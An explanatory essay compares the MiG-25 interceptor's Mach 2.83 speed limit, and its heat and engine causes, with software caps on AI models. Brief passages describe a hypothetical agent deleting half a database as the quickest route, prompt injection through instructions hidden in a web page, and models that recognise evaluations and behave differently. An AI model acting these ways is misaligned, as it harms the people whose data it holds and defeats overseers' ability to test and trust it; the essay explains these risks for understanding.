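# The MiG-25's Mach 2.83 speed limit and software caps on AI capabilities

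## Capability, limits and caps: the terms of the comparison

The MiG-25 is a twin-engined Soviet interceptor, built to climb quickly towards bombers and reconnaissance aircraft and shoot them down. The Mikoyan-Gurevich design bureau flew the first prototype in 1964, the type entered service in 1970, and production ended in 1984 after 1,186 aircraft. The engines gave enough thrust for about Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound), but Soviet pilots were told not to exceed Mach 2.83 because beyond it the engines tended to overheat and overspeed (turn faster than their parts could bear). In the early 1970s, observers reportedly tracked a MiG-25 at Mach 3.2 over the Sinai peninsula. Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who defected to Japan in his own MiG-25 in 1976, later told American interviewers that the Sinai flight had damaged both engines beyond repair, according to the aviation magazine Jetrader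 (2017).

Many artificial intelligence (AI) models are also held below what they can do. A language model, a program that answers written requests with text, may have learned enough biology from its training material to help someone make a weapon. Its developer can train it to decline such requests, add filters or restrict who may use it, but these steps don't necessarily remove the knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models could give such help, either. The evidence that the MiG-25 could exceed its limit is clearer, since observers had watched one fly at Mach 3.2.

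The MiG-25's speed limit and software caps on AI are both deliberate limits that keep a machine below its best performance. The Soviet limit was an instruction to pilots, who could break it by pushing the throttles forward and obeyed it mainly to avoid damaging the engines. AI safeguards come in several forms, and few of them work this way, which weakens the comparison.

### Mach number, capability, derating and redline

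NASA's *Beginner's Guide to Compressible Aerodynamics* defines a Mach number as the speed of an aircraft divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels at 761 miles per hour (1,225 km/h) on an average day at sea level, NASA notes, and more slowly at altitude, so the same Mach number is a lower speed at altitude. Mach 2.83 is about 3,000 km/h in the cold air where the MiG-25 flew fastest, and would be nearly 3,470 km/h at sea level. But Belenko put the aircraft's sea-level limit at only Mach 0.98, according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) folder on his defection.

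Capability is what a system can do when nothing holds it back and someone uses it as well as possible. It depends on the set-up, so a single figure such as a top speed doesn't fully describe it. The design bureau removed equipment from its MiG-25 prototypes to lighten them for world-record attempts. The permitted speed also varied with the load, since Belenko reported high-altitude limits of Mach 2.83 with missiles and Mach 3.0 without. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues explain that an AI model does better on hard problems when it can use more computing power on each answer, or when developers add software that lets it plan and use other programs. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. Any figure for a model's capability therefore describes its performance in the best set-up tried so far.

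Derating means running a component below its maximum rating to make it safer or longer-lasting. A power transistor rated for 100 watts with its case at 25 °C may handle only about 40 watts when the case reaches 65 °C, and a careful designer plans for the lower number. For airliners, *Reduced and Derated Takeoff Thrust (Power) Procedures* (1988), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes two ways of taking off on less than full thrust. Derated thrust has its own limitations and performance data in the flight manual, and its setting is an operating limit. Reduced thrust is the pilot's choice for a particular takeoff. It can be as low as 75 percent of the normal figure, and the pilot may return to full takeoff thrust at any time. Two aircraft can therefore take off at the same thrust, one because of an operating limit and the other because its pilot chose that setting.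 Operators that use reduced thrust must also make an occasional takeoff at the full setting and have a way to check that full thrust is still available.

A redline is a mark on an instrument showing the value that operators are told not to exceed. On a light aircraft, the red line on the airspeed indicator marks the never-exceed speed, above which "structural damage or structural failure may result", according to a pilots' handbook quoted by the US pilots' association AOPA. AOPA explains that flying a jet a few hundredths of a Mach number over the line does not reduce its control margins, though the handling becomes slightly less predictable. The Mach meter in Belenko's aircraft had its red line at 2.8. The line shows the pilot the limit but is not connected to the throttle.

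### Inability, damage limits and software caps

An inability is a limit that holds because the system cannot do the thing, whatever its operators are ordered to do or willing to risk. One of the MiG-25's inabilities was in its radar. The first examination of Belenko's aircraft found no evidence that the radar could look down and find targets flying below the plane, according to the report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Inabilities generally end when somebody builds something new, and the Soviet Union dealt with this one by fitting a different radar.

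A damage limit is one that an operator can exceed, but at the risk of harming the machine. The red line on a car's rev counter marks such a limit. Past it, the engine keeps turning, usually without failing at once, but the chance of breaking something rises. Mach 2.83 was also a damage limit. Although it was a written rule, the Soviet authorities chose that speed because of what happened to engines beyond it.

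A software cap is a limit that code, training or access rules place on a system that still has the ability to exceed it. Mopeds have a similar kind of limit. British law defines a moped partly by its top speed, now 45 km/h, and manufacturers commonly meet the definition by fitting a restrictor. The old Honda C50 used a mechanical governor that disrupted the ignition timing as speed rose, reducing the engine's power. An electronic engine controller can do the same with a few lines of code. The engine can still drive the moped faster, and anyone who can change the controller's settings can remove the limit.

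For AI, the term "software cap" is used somewhat loosely. It covers both training a model to decline a request, which changes the model, and restricting who may open an account, which does not, because both leave the ability in place. If training deleted the ability, the result would be an inability rather than a cap. A cap and an inability can look the same from outside, because a model that never answers a certain question may be declining or may have no answer.

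One machine is often under several limits at once. A car manufacturer sets a rev limiter in software to keep drivers away from a nearby damage limit, and the engine runs out of power at some speed above both. Belenko's unit allowed its pilots only Mach 2.5, Jetrader reports, in an aircraft with a red line at Mach 2.8 and enough thrust for Mach 3.2. The operator normally meets only the lowest limit. If that limit is removed, the next one applies, and it may be slightly or much higher. A chatbot that declines to design a pathogen might be good or bad at designing one if the refusal were removed, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

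### Weights, training, deployment and agents

A current AI model is a network of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers during training, adjusting them to reduce the model's mistakes on a vast number of examples. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced models, treats them as central to the debate over openness in AI. The weights are stored as computer files, so anyone who copies those files also gets the model's abilities.

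In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then refines the model, with less computing and a good deal of human labour. Developers may use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training adds ability and has supplied a growing share of recent gains. Developers also usually do refusal training at this stage, teaching the model to decline certain requests. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training and post-training.

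The public normally uses AI models through a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that connects several models, which have included GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. A system can also include a classifier, a separate program that judges whether to block a request or an answer. A developer can therefore place a cap in the model's weights, in the software around them, or in the terms of access.

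Developers release models in two main ways. A provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a web page, or connect their own programs to it through an application programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. It also stresses that the risks of releasing weights are irreversible. A provider can quickly change a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

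Some AI systems, called agents, plan towards a goal and work through tasks with many steps, with little or no human oversight. They can create files, take actions on websites or hand work to other agents. An agent can therefore carry out a bad idea itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

### Misuse by users and a model's own conduct

Some limits restrict what people can obtain from a model, and others restrict what the model does without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar division between malicious use and malfunctions. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is attempting misuse, and a cap against misuse works if that person doesn't get the help. The second kind of limit is relevant when a company tells an agent to tidy up a database and the agent deletes half the records because that is the quickest way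 to do it, even though no user was malicious or asked for anything forbidden.

The two problems need different remedies, so a provider that has dealt thoroughly with one may have done very little about the other. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't protect the database. Confining the AI agent to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), or giving it only the permissions its task requires, protects the records but doesn't change its answers about nerve agents.

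Some cases are mixed. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material such as a web page, and an agent that reads the page while working follows them against its user's interests. The malicious person is not the user, so a cap applied only to the user's requests does not cover the hidden instructions.

Limits on conduct are also hard to test. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document that some advanced models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere than it appears.

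The MiG-25 is a reasonable model for a person pushing a machine past its limit, as an AI user might, but it shows almost nothing about machines that pursue a goal past a limit by themselves. The pilot was the one who could exceed Mach 2.83, and the aircraft had no goals that might lead it past that speed without him. Its automatic controls could fly everything except takeoff and landing, but they followed a few waypoints and turning points that the American analysts thought someone had probably programmed before the flight.

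### Four questions to put to any limit

The same four questions apply to every limit on a machine, whether the limit comes from a ladder's length or a chatbot's training.

1. What enforces it? The answer may be physics, the prospect of a wrecked engine, an order, a program, a pattern of behaviour that training has put into a model, or a contract. Many limits have more than one of these behind them, and the one that people cite is not always the one doing the work.
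2. Who can lift it? This covers both permission and means. A pilot may abandon reduced takeoff thrust with the regulator's blessing, while a teenager who defeats the governor on a moped has the means without the permission. The skill, money and time that lifting the limit takes are part of the answer.
3. Who pays when somebody exceeds it? The cost can fall on the person who broke the limit, on the owner of the machine, or on strangers who had no part in the decision.
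4. How would anyone notice? Some breaches leave scrap metal and some leave an entry in a log. Where they leave no trace, a limit that people break every day looks the same as one that holds.

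## How heat and engine limits produced the figure of Mach 2.83

Heat explains most of the MiG-25's speed limit, though it is less certain which part of the aircraft was most at risk. The usual explanation is that the engines overheated and overspeeded above Mach 2.83. But the airframe and fuel also had to stay within safe temperatures. The Soviet government had also asked for almost exactly this speed, and the later MiG-31 has the same limit with different engines.

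### How hot the air gets

Air that strikes the nose of an aircraft or the front edge of a wing comes almost to rest against it, and the energy of its motion turns into heat. The temperature that the air reaches is called the stagnation temperature. Engineers calculate it from the Mach number, M, and the temperature of the surrounding air, T:

T0 = T(1 + 0.2M²)

Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The 0.2 comes from the ratio of air's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume, which is 1.4. Subtracting 1 from that ratio and halving the result gives 0.2. In the standard atmosphere that engineers use for these calculations, the air between about 11 and 20 km up has a constant temperature of 216.65 K, or −56.5 °C. The MiG-25 cruised at 19 to 21 km, near the top of this layer.

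At Mach 2.83, M² is 8.01, so the expression in brackets is 2.60 and T0 is 564 K, or about 290 °C. An energy calculation gives the same answer. The aircraft moves through the air at 835 metres per second, so each kilogram of air has about 349 kilojoules of kinetic energy relative to the aircraft. Warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1.005 kilojoules, so stopping the air heats it by 347 degrees.

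| Mach number | Speed at −56.5 °C | Stagnation temperature | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,120 km/h | 116.8 °C | Top speed of the earlier MiG-21 |
| 2.35 | 2,500 km/h | 182.8 °C | MiG-25's design cruising speed |
| 2.83 | 3,010 km/h | 290.5 °C | MiG-25's service limit |
| 3.0 | 3,190 km/h | 333.5 °C | Limit without missiles, according to Belenko |
| 3.2 | 3,400 km/h | 387.2 °C | Speed reported over Sinai |

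The heating grows with the square of the speed, so at Mach 3.2, which is 13 percent faster than Mach 2.83, the air gets almost 100 degrees hotter.

The speed at which the aircraft overheats also depends on the temperature of the surrounding air. If the air is 10 degrees warmer than standard, the stagnation temperature at Mach 2.83 rises by 26 degrees, and the aircraft reaches 290 °C at about Mach 2.73. If the air is 10 degrees colder than standard, the aircraft reaches 290 °C at Mach 2.94. A fixed Mach limit is therefore only a rough guard against overheating. The MiG-25 also had a more direct safeguard, a cockpit lamp that reportedly lit when the airframe reached 290 °C, and the pilot then had to slow down.

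The lamp's setting of 290 °C is almost exactly the stagnation temperature at Mach 2.83, which suggests that the lamp and the speed limit guarded against the same thing. However, most of an aircraft's skin stays cooler than the stagnation temperature, because air flowing along it doesn't come fully to rest and the metal radiates some heat away. One estimate puts the MiG-25's nose at 300 °C at Mach 3, about 33 degrees below the calculated stagnation temperature. If the nose stayed cooler in the same proportion at other speeds, it would reach 290 °C at about Mach 2.96. The match is therefore close only if the lamp's sensor measured close to the full stagnation temperature, as a probe in the airstream would.

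### Why the designers used steel

Aluminium, the usual material for aircraft, begins to fail and deform at about 130 °C. The stagnation temperature reaches that level at roughly Mach 2.1, so an aluminium aircraft could not fly for long at the speeds planned for the MiG-25.

Titanium was the ideal replacement because it is light and keeps its strength when hot, but it was expensive and hard to work, and the design bureau could not stop thin sheets of it from cracking during welding. Marinkovic (1981), in *The MiG-25, a Very High Speed Interceptor and Reconnaissance Aircraft*, an article translated for the US Air Force, suggests that lack of time also pushed the designers towards proven methods. They chose a heavier nickel steel, which makes up about 80 percent of the structure. Another 11 percent is aluminium, and 8 or 9 percent is titanium, which they kept for places such as the leading edges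 of the wings and tail, where the heating was worst.

Steel also allowed the builders to weld the fuel tanks directly into the structure. Marinkovic explains that this did away with rubbery seals, which deteriorate at high temperatures. The MiG-25's tanks held about 14 tonnes of fuel and filled some 70 percent of its internal volume. On the American B-70, a Mach 3 bomber, leaking welds in the tanks delayed the first flight by a year.

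The main structure may have had some margin above 290 °C, since steel doesn't suddenly fail at that temperature, but other parts were more sensitive to heat. The canopy was heat-resistant Plexiglas and reportedly became too hot at top speed for the pilot to touch with a bare hand. The radar, the other electronics and the cockpit all needed cooling and insulation. An airframe temperature limit protects whichever part fails first, which may not be the steel.

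### The requirement for 3,000 km/h

In early 1958 the Soviet Union issued a requirement for piloted interceptors that could reach 3,000 km/h and heights of up to 27 km. The American B-58 bomber could fly at Mach 2, and the B-70, then in development, was meant to reach Mach 3. An interceptor could be slightly slower than the B-70 and still meet it head-on. The Mikoyan-Gurevich bureau began work on the aircraft that became the MiG-25 in mid-1959.

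Sound travels at about 1,062 km/h in air at −56.5 °C, so 3,000 km/h is Mach 2.82. The service limit of Mach 2.83 is about 3,006 km/h. The limit therefore appears to be the 3,000 km/h that the government had ordered, expressed as a Mach number.

This match and the match with the warning lamp are not independent evidence and might have a single cause, because speed and air temperature together determine the stagnation temperature. At 3,000 km/h in air at −56.5 °C, it is about 289 °C. If the designers started with the required speed, they would have had to choose materials, fuel and cooling for roughly that temperature, and 290 °C would have been a natural setting for the lamp.

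This explanation is an inference from arithmetic, and a match with round numbers can easily be a coincidence. Mach 2.8, the red line on Belenko's Mach meter and the top speed Marinkovic lists, corresponds to about 2,970 km/h and 283 °C, which would also look like a fair match. The order of events gives the inference some further support, since the requirement came first and the bureau had reason to design for it. The government had not asked for extra speed, which would have required the aircraft to withstand more heat.

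### How the R-15 engine worked at high speed

The MiG-25 has two R-15 turbojets. In a turbojet, the intake slows the air and a compressor squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine, which turns the compressor through a shaft. The gas then leaves through the exhaust as a jet. An afterburner burns more fuel behind the turbine for extra thrust.

Sergei Tumansky's design bureau developed the R-15 in the late 1950s for the Tupolev Tu-121, a fast, high-flying cruise missile. The government cancelled the missile, but the Tu-123 reconnaissance drone reused its basic design and engine. Mikoyan-Gurevich also built an experimental aircraft, the Ye-150, to test the engine. A cruise missile's engine only has to last one flight, but an interceptor's has to be reusable, so the MiG-25's version, the R-15B-300, was modified to last longer. It also had the first electronic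 controls on a Soviet engine, and produced up to 11,200 kilograms of thrust with the afterburner lit.

The R-15 was mostly steel and mechanically simple, with a five-stage compressor and a single-stage turbine on one shaft. The compressor raised the air's pressure by a factor of only about 4.75. Marinkovic, who calls the engine the RD-31, gives what seems to be a pressure ratio of 7, but acknowledges that the Soviet Union had published little about the aircraft. Even a ratio of 7 would be low for an engine meant for ordinary speeds.

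A low ratio suits very fast flight because the intake does much of the compressing. Air slows down in the intake and its pressure rises, which is called ram compression. In an intake with no losses, the pressure rises by a factor of (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5, which is 1.7 at Mach 0.9, 13.5 at Mach 2.35 and 28 at Mach 2.83. Real intakes lose some of this pressure to shock waves, but at high speed the compressor still receives already dense air.

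This made the R-15 inefficient at low speed and much better at high speed. In subsonic cruise it used about 50 percent more fuel per unit of thrust than the early F100, the engine of the American F-15. With afterburners lit, the two engines were nearly equally efficient, although the F100 was a much newer design. The MiG-25's range at its supersonic cruising speed was only 230 km shorter than at Mach 0.9.

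Ram compression also heats the air. At Mach 2.83, air reaches the compressor at about 290 °C, and the compressor heats it further. On a 15 °C day, raising the air's pressure by a factor of 4.75 would warm it by at least 160 degrees. A compressor turning at a given speed does roughly the same work on each kilogram of air whatever its temperature, so at Mach 2.83 the air would reach the burners at about 450 °C or more. At Mach 3.2 it would be nearer 550 °C.

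The R-15's turbine can withstand gas only up to a certain temperature, and Marinkovic notes that it has no cooling. As the air arriving at the burners gets hotter, the engine can add less heat before the gas reaches that limit. Between Mach 2.83 and Mach 3.2, this margin shrinks by nearly 100 degrees, and the turbine overheats unless the fuel supply falls to match.

Calculating the exact speed at which this would happen requires a reliable figure for the turbine's temperature limit, and the published figures conflict. Marinkovic gives the gas temperature at the turbine inlet as 1,120 K (847 °C), while another published figure is 942 °C. The 95-degree difference is about equal to the extra heating between Mach 2.83 and Mach 3.2, so a calculation could put the engine's limit at either speed, depending on which figure is used.

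The afterburner helps explain how the MiG-25 could have thrust to spare when its turbines were near their limit. It burns fuel in gas that has already passed through the turbine, so it can keep adding thrust without heating the turbine blades. The aircraft had enough thrust for Mach 3.2, but the rest of the engine could not necessarily withstand that speed.

### How an engine overspeeds

An engine's shaft settles at the speed where the turbine supplies the power the compressor needs. If the engine receives more fuel than this balance requires, the gas gets hotter, the turbine produces more power and the shaft speeds up. A drop in pressure behind the turbine can also speed up the shaft, because the gas expands further through the blades and gives up more energy. The fuel control has to correct any such imbalance quickly, or the engine will keep accelerating.

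Hot intake air makes the engine's fuel flow harder to control. The way a compressor handles air depends on its shaft speed divided by the square root of the air's temperature in kelvin. At full speed, a compressor therefore behaves as it would at 71 percent of full speed on a 15 °C day when the aircraft is flying at Mach 2.83, and at 66 percent when it is flying at Mach 3.2. The engine takes in less air than it would at the same shaft speed in cooler conditions, so a fuel control set up for cooler air may supply too much fuel.

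To perform at Mach 3.2 as it did at Mach 2.83, the compressor would have to turn about 8 percent faster. The outward pull on the spinning blades grows with the square of the shaft speed, so it would increase by 17 percent. The blades would also be hotter and therefore less able to bear the extra load. Too much fuel causes both overspeed and overheating, and each can make the other worse.

This account comes from the general theory of turbojets. It explains how an R-15 could have run out of control, but Soviet test records might show a more specific fault, such as a fuel pump or control unit that could not reduce fuel flow enough.

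### Engine, airframe, fuel or stability?

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the engine set the limit. The reported Mach 3.2 flight ruined both engines, but the aircraft held together. The design bureau also tried the more powerful R-15BF2-300 engine in a programme to raise the MiG-25's top speed, which would have made little sense if the airframe could not go any faster. The resulting prototype, the MiG-25M, never entered production.

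Pilots could fly at Mach 2.83 for no more than five minutes, because longer flight risked overheating the airframe and fuel. This time limit is harder to explain by the engines alone, since a shaft that turns too fast is dangerous immediately. The air around the aircraft reaches its full temperature almost at once, but thick metal and tonnes of fuel take minutes to warm up. A limit measured in minutes therefore suggests that the Soviet authorities were worried about slow heating.

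The fuel was T-6, a special kerosene with an ignition point of 54 °C according to Marinkovic, far below the temperature of the air striking the aircraft at full speed. The large mass of fuel could absorb a good deal of heat, but less as the tanks emptied, so an aircraft near the end of its flight would warm up faster than one that had just taken off. At 3,000 km/h, an interceptor could cover 250 km in five minutes, a useful distance when chasing a bomber.

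A record flight suggests that the five-minute rule had some safety margin. In October 1967 the test pilot Mikhail Komarov averaged 2,981.5 km/h over a 500 km circuit, which took about ten minutes. In standard air that is Mach 2.81, so he flew close to the service limit for about twice the permitted time. But the bureau had lightened the prototypes for record attempts, and a few flights by test pilots don't show what hundreds of ordinary aircraft could have withstood over years of service.

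Belenko reported a higher limit, Mach 3.0, for aircraft without missiles, which airframe temperature alone does not easily explain. Removing the missiles does not lower the stagnation temperature, which at Mach 3.0 is about 43 degrees above the setting of the warning lamp. It does reduce drag, however, so the engines would need less thrust to hold a given speed. The missiles may also have had their own heat limits and may have affected the aircraft's stability.

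Stability is a third possible reason for the limit. As a supersonic aircraft flies faster, its tail fins produce less sideways force for each degree of yaw, relative to the pressure of the oncoming air. In the simplest theory, that force is proportional to 1/√(M² − 1), which falls by about 20 percent between Mach 2.35 and Mach 2.83 and by a further 13 percent by Mach 3.2. The fuselage ahead of the wing still tends to swing the nose further off course, so the fins have less force to spare for straightening the aircraft. If one engine failed at these speeds, the thrust of the other would also yaw the aircraft. The designers rejected engines mounted under the wings because uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft too strongly.

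There is less evidence that stability set the limit than that heat did. The theory shows that the aircraft would have become gradually less stable as it went faster, with no sudden change near Mach 2.83. Stability may therefore have been a good reason to avoid Mach 3.2, even if it didn't determine the exact limit.

The force of the air on the structure probably does not explain the limit. At Mach 2.83 and 20 km, where the air is thin, the pressure due to the aircraft's motion is about 31 kilopascals. At sea level, it is about 51 kilopascals at Mach 0.85, which Marinkovic gives as the maximum speed there.

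### The MiG-31 has the same limit

The MiG-31, a development of the MiG-25 that first flew in 1975, is the best available comparison. Its D-30F6 turbofans (jet engines that send some of their air around the burners) each produce up to 152 kilonewtons of thrust, against about 110 for the MiG-25's R-15. Its high-altitude speed limit is still Mach 2.83, and the reason given is temperature. Like the MiG-25, it has enough thrust to exceed Mach 3, but doing so routinely would shorten the life of its engines and airframe unacceptably.

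The limit shared by the two aircraft is easier to explain by something they have in common, such as the temperature of the air at that speed or a decision to design for 3,000 km/h, than by a weakness peculiar to the R-15. A new engine should have changed a limit set by such a weakness, and two such different engines are unlikely to become unsafe at the same Mach number.

The comparison has weaknesses. The MiG-31's designers may have kept the old figure because it was fast enough, and then ordered an engine to suit it. They were more concerned with range, radar and speed at low altitude. They also tripled the share of light alloys in the airframe, which suggests they were not trying to make it withstand higher temperatures. The MiG-31 is 49 percent nickel steel and 33 percent light alloys, while the MiG-25 is 80 percent steel and 11 percent aluminium. The MiG-31 therefore counts against an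 explanation based only on the R-15, but it does not show that the MiG-25's engines were safe beyond Mach 2.83.

The most plausible explanation is that the designers aimed for 3,000 km/h and chose the structure, fuel and cooling for that speed. The engines turned out to have enough thrust to go faster, but neither they nor other parts of the aircraft could withstand the heat for long. If so, describing the MiG-25 as "derated" from Mach 3.2 is misleading, because Mach 3.2 was probably never a rating, only a speed that the aircraft had enough thrust to reach.

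## How the MiG-25's limit was enforced and what happened beyond it

According to the published evidence, nothing in a MiG-25 physically stopped the pilot from exceeding Mach 2.83. He had a red line on his Mach meter, a lamp that warned of airframe overheating, a time limit for flight at top speed, and orders from his unit. If he flew faster, he risked ruining both engines and perhaps not getting home. Soviet and Indian crews reportedly exceeded the limit, though the evidence for most of these flights is weak.

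### Whether the aircraft had an automatic limiter

The MiG-25 already had most of the parts an automatic speed limiter would need. American and Japanese specialists examined Belenko's aircraft at Hakodate, the Japanese airport where he had landed, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) described the early findings in a report dated 24 September 1976, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The engine had a main fuel control, a separate afterburner fuel control, and two tachometer-generators, which measure shaft speed. The intake had what looked like a temperature sensor. Engineers could have linked such parts to reduce the fuel supply when the aircraft flew too fast.

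The DIA report doesn't mention any such link. That alone is weak evidence, because the American team had done only three days of hands-on work, the agency called its information fragmentary, and officials removed some passages before releasing the report. The later examination was much more thorough. According to the history website HistoryNet, technicians spent two months taking the aircraft apart completely, and Belenko had brought a copy of its training manual. Jetrader's account of what the inspectors learned mentions the red line but no limiter. However, no Western pilot ever flew the aircraft, so nobody in the West checked this in flight.

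The warning lamp also suggests that the pilot was responsible for slowing down. He would hardly have needed the instruction to reduce speed when the lamp lit if the controls had cut the thrust automatically. An automatic limiter would also have had to account for the load, since Belenko gave a higher maximum speed for an aircraft without missiles than for one with them.

The engines probably had some automatic protection, since a turbojet's fuel control normally holds the shaft near a chosen speed. But this limits only the engine's speed, so a pilot could keep accelerating the aircraft until the control could no longer hold the shaft at its normal rate. If the reports of overspeeding engines are right, this protection failed somewhere beyond Mach 2.83.

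The MiG-25's limit on hard manoeuvres seems to have worked the same way. The absolute maximum was 4.5 g (4.5 times the force of gravity), but one pilot reportedly pulled 11.5 g by accident while practising a low-altitude dogfight. The aircraft held together, but the strain bent the airframe beyond repair.

### The speeds that Belenko reported

The DIA listed the speeds Belenko gave beside its own estimates:

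| Conditions | Reported by Belenko | Assessed by the DIA |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Mach 0.98 (640 knots) | Mach 0.82 (540 knots) |
| Above 57,000 feet (17.4 km), with missiles | Mach 2.83 | Mach 2.80 |
| Above 57,000 feet, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 |

The DIA had based its aerodynamic estimates on photographs of the reconnaissance version in East Germany. Those estimates matched Belenko's figures closely at high altitude but were much too low at sea level, probably because the analysts had not allowed for so much steel in the aircraft's skin. If the DIA reached its high-altitude figures without Soviet documents, the match suggests that Mach 2.83 reflected the aircraft's real properties rather than an arbitrary choice. The Mach 3.0 figure could be either the speed the rules allowed or the fastest the aircraft could usefully go, because the table's heading is "maximum speeds"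 while the text calls the pilot's figures speed limits.

The Mach 2.5 limit in Belenko's unit is consistent with the DIA's table if Mach 2.83 was the limit for the type and Mach 2.5 was the unit's own rule. The two limits differ by about 350 km/h in standard air. Typical interceptions took place near Mach 2.5 to make the engines last longer. The reduction from Mach 2.83 to Mach 2.5 was therefore a derating in the ordinary sense, unlike the gap between Mach 2.83 and Mach 3.2.

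Belenko's instructors or commanders had also warned his group that the aircraft became very difficult to control beyond Mach 2.8, Jetrader reports. This supports the idea that stability was one reason for the limit. It also gave pilots a more personal reason to obey than engine wear did, since losing control at 20 km would put them in danger.

Some Americans doubted that Belenko could tell them much. *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976), a magazine article published two months after he defected, described him as less helpful than intelligence officials had hoped and unlikely to know more than how his plane worked. Some analysts in Washington speculated that the Soviet Union had sent him to show that the US Air Force was overreacting to an imagined threat.

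Neither doubt gives much reason to distrust Belenko's speed figures. Any MiG-25 pilot would have needed to know his aircraft's limits. An agent sent to make the MiG-25 look harmless would be expected to understate its performance, but Belenko's figures matched or exceeded the DIA's in every row of the table.

### The Mach 3.2 flight over Sinai

In the story of the Sinai flight, the speed came from radar tracking, which later accounts usually attribute to Israel, and the report of ruined engines came through Belenko. The earliest detailed version in print appears to be John Barron's book *MiG Pilot*. Publishers Weekly's review of the book (*MiG Pilot*, December 1979) describes Barron as a *Reader's Digest* editor who recounts Belenko's story. The book therefore appeared several years after the flight, and Barron was retelling what others had told him.

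Somebody probably tracked MiG-25s in the area. The Soviet Union sent four reconnaissance MiG-25s to Egypt in 1971, and they flew over Israeli-held Sinai about 20 times before leaving in July 1972. The article *Bonanza or Bust?*, published three years before the review of Barron's book, mentioned that the United States had tracked the reconnaissance version over long distances in the Middle East, but it gives no speeds.

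Radar measures an aircraft's speed over the ground, so converting it to a Mach number requires the wind and air temperature. An uncorrected tailwind of 100 km/h would add about 0.09 to the result. Making a true Mach 2.83 look like Mach 3.2 would take combined errors of about 390 km/h, which the weather is unlikely to explain. A good radar track would therefore be strong evidence that the pilot broke the limit, even if his exact speed was nearer Mach 3.1. But the usual retellings omit the radar data, the exact date and the pilot's name, so it is hard to judge how good the track was.

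The evidence for the engine damage is weaker. Belenko flew interceptors in the Soviet Far East, while a separate reconnaissance detachment flew the Sinai missions, so he was probably repeating what he had heard. Soviet commanders also wanted pilots to stay below the limit, which gave them a reason to pass on such a story, whether true or exaggerated.

Still, a MiG-25 probably flew well past Mach 2.83 over Sinai, and doing so quite possibly wrecked its engines. The air entering them at Mach 3.2 would have been almost 100 degrees hotter than at the service limit. But we can't tell from a single flight whether Mach 3.2 always ruins an R-15, or how many minutes it takes.

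### Longer use of the afterburner in Egypt

The deployment to Egypt is also the best example of the Soviets relaxing one of the aircraft's limits. The main account is *Foxbats Over the Sinai* (2010), a blog article that cites Yefim Gordon and Dmitriy Komissarov's 2009 history of the Mikoyan design bureau as its source. By 1970, operational testing had revealed so many faults that the Soviet air force and air defence forces were reconsidering whether to accept the MiG-25. Aleksey Minayev, a deputy minister who had worked on the aircraft as an engineer, suggested sending it to the Middle East to show what it could do.

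Technicians from the test programme and a team from Tumansky's engine bureau went with the four aircraft. Test flights over Egypt began in April 1971. The engine team's adjustments let pilots use full afterburner for 40 minutes at a time, compared with three minutes during testing in the Soviet Union. The first operational mission followed on 10 October.

The old limit would have made that mission very difficult. Two MiG-25s flew at high speed along the coast from the Nile Delta to the Israel-Lebanon border, a distance of at least 300 km. Even at Mach 2.83, that takes six minutes each way.

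The new 40-minute limit may hardly have restricted pilots. *Foxbats Over the Sinai* puts fuel use at full afterburner at 1,000 pounds (454 kg) a minute. At that rate the MiG-25's 14 tonnes of internal fuel would last about 31 minutes, even if takeoff and climb used none of it, so a pilot without an extra tank would run out of fuel before reaching the limit.

The blog says only that the engineers managed to "tweak" the engines, so it isn't clear what they changed. They may have modified the engines by altering the fuel settings or replacing parts. Or they may have left the engines unchanged and learned from test flights that the three-minute limit was too cautious.

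The article's other figures call for some caution. It gives the aircraft's speed as Mach 3 and as a kilometre a second, which would be about Mach 3.4 in standard air. It also gives two minutes for flying the length of the Suez Canal, which is more than 160 km long and would take about three minutes at Mach 3. When Israeli fighters fired on a MiG-25 in November 1971, it was flying at Mach 3 according to this article but Mach 2.5 according to another account. The reported skin temperature of 303 °C would fit a speed of about Mach 2.9, slightly over the service limit. The increase from 3 to 40 minutes may well have happened, since the blog cites a detailed history of the design bureau, but the exact figures need support from Soviet engine records.

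The change did not raise the speed limit for ordinary units, judging by the figures Belenko gave five years later. The detachment in Egypt had only four aircraft, flew about two missions a month and had the engine's designers on hand to inspect the results. A normal interceptor regiment had many more aircraft to keep flying and would have gained little from wearing out their engines.

### Indian flights beyond Mach 2.83

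India used the MiG-25 for reconnaissance until 2006. In May 1997, an Indian pilot reportedly flew one faster than Mach 3 over Pakistan, at an altitude of about 20 km, after photographing sites there. People on the ground heard a sonic boom, and Pakistan's government argued that the pilot caused it on purpose to show that no Pakistani aircraft could reach him. India denied the whole incident.

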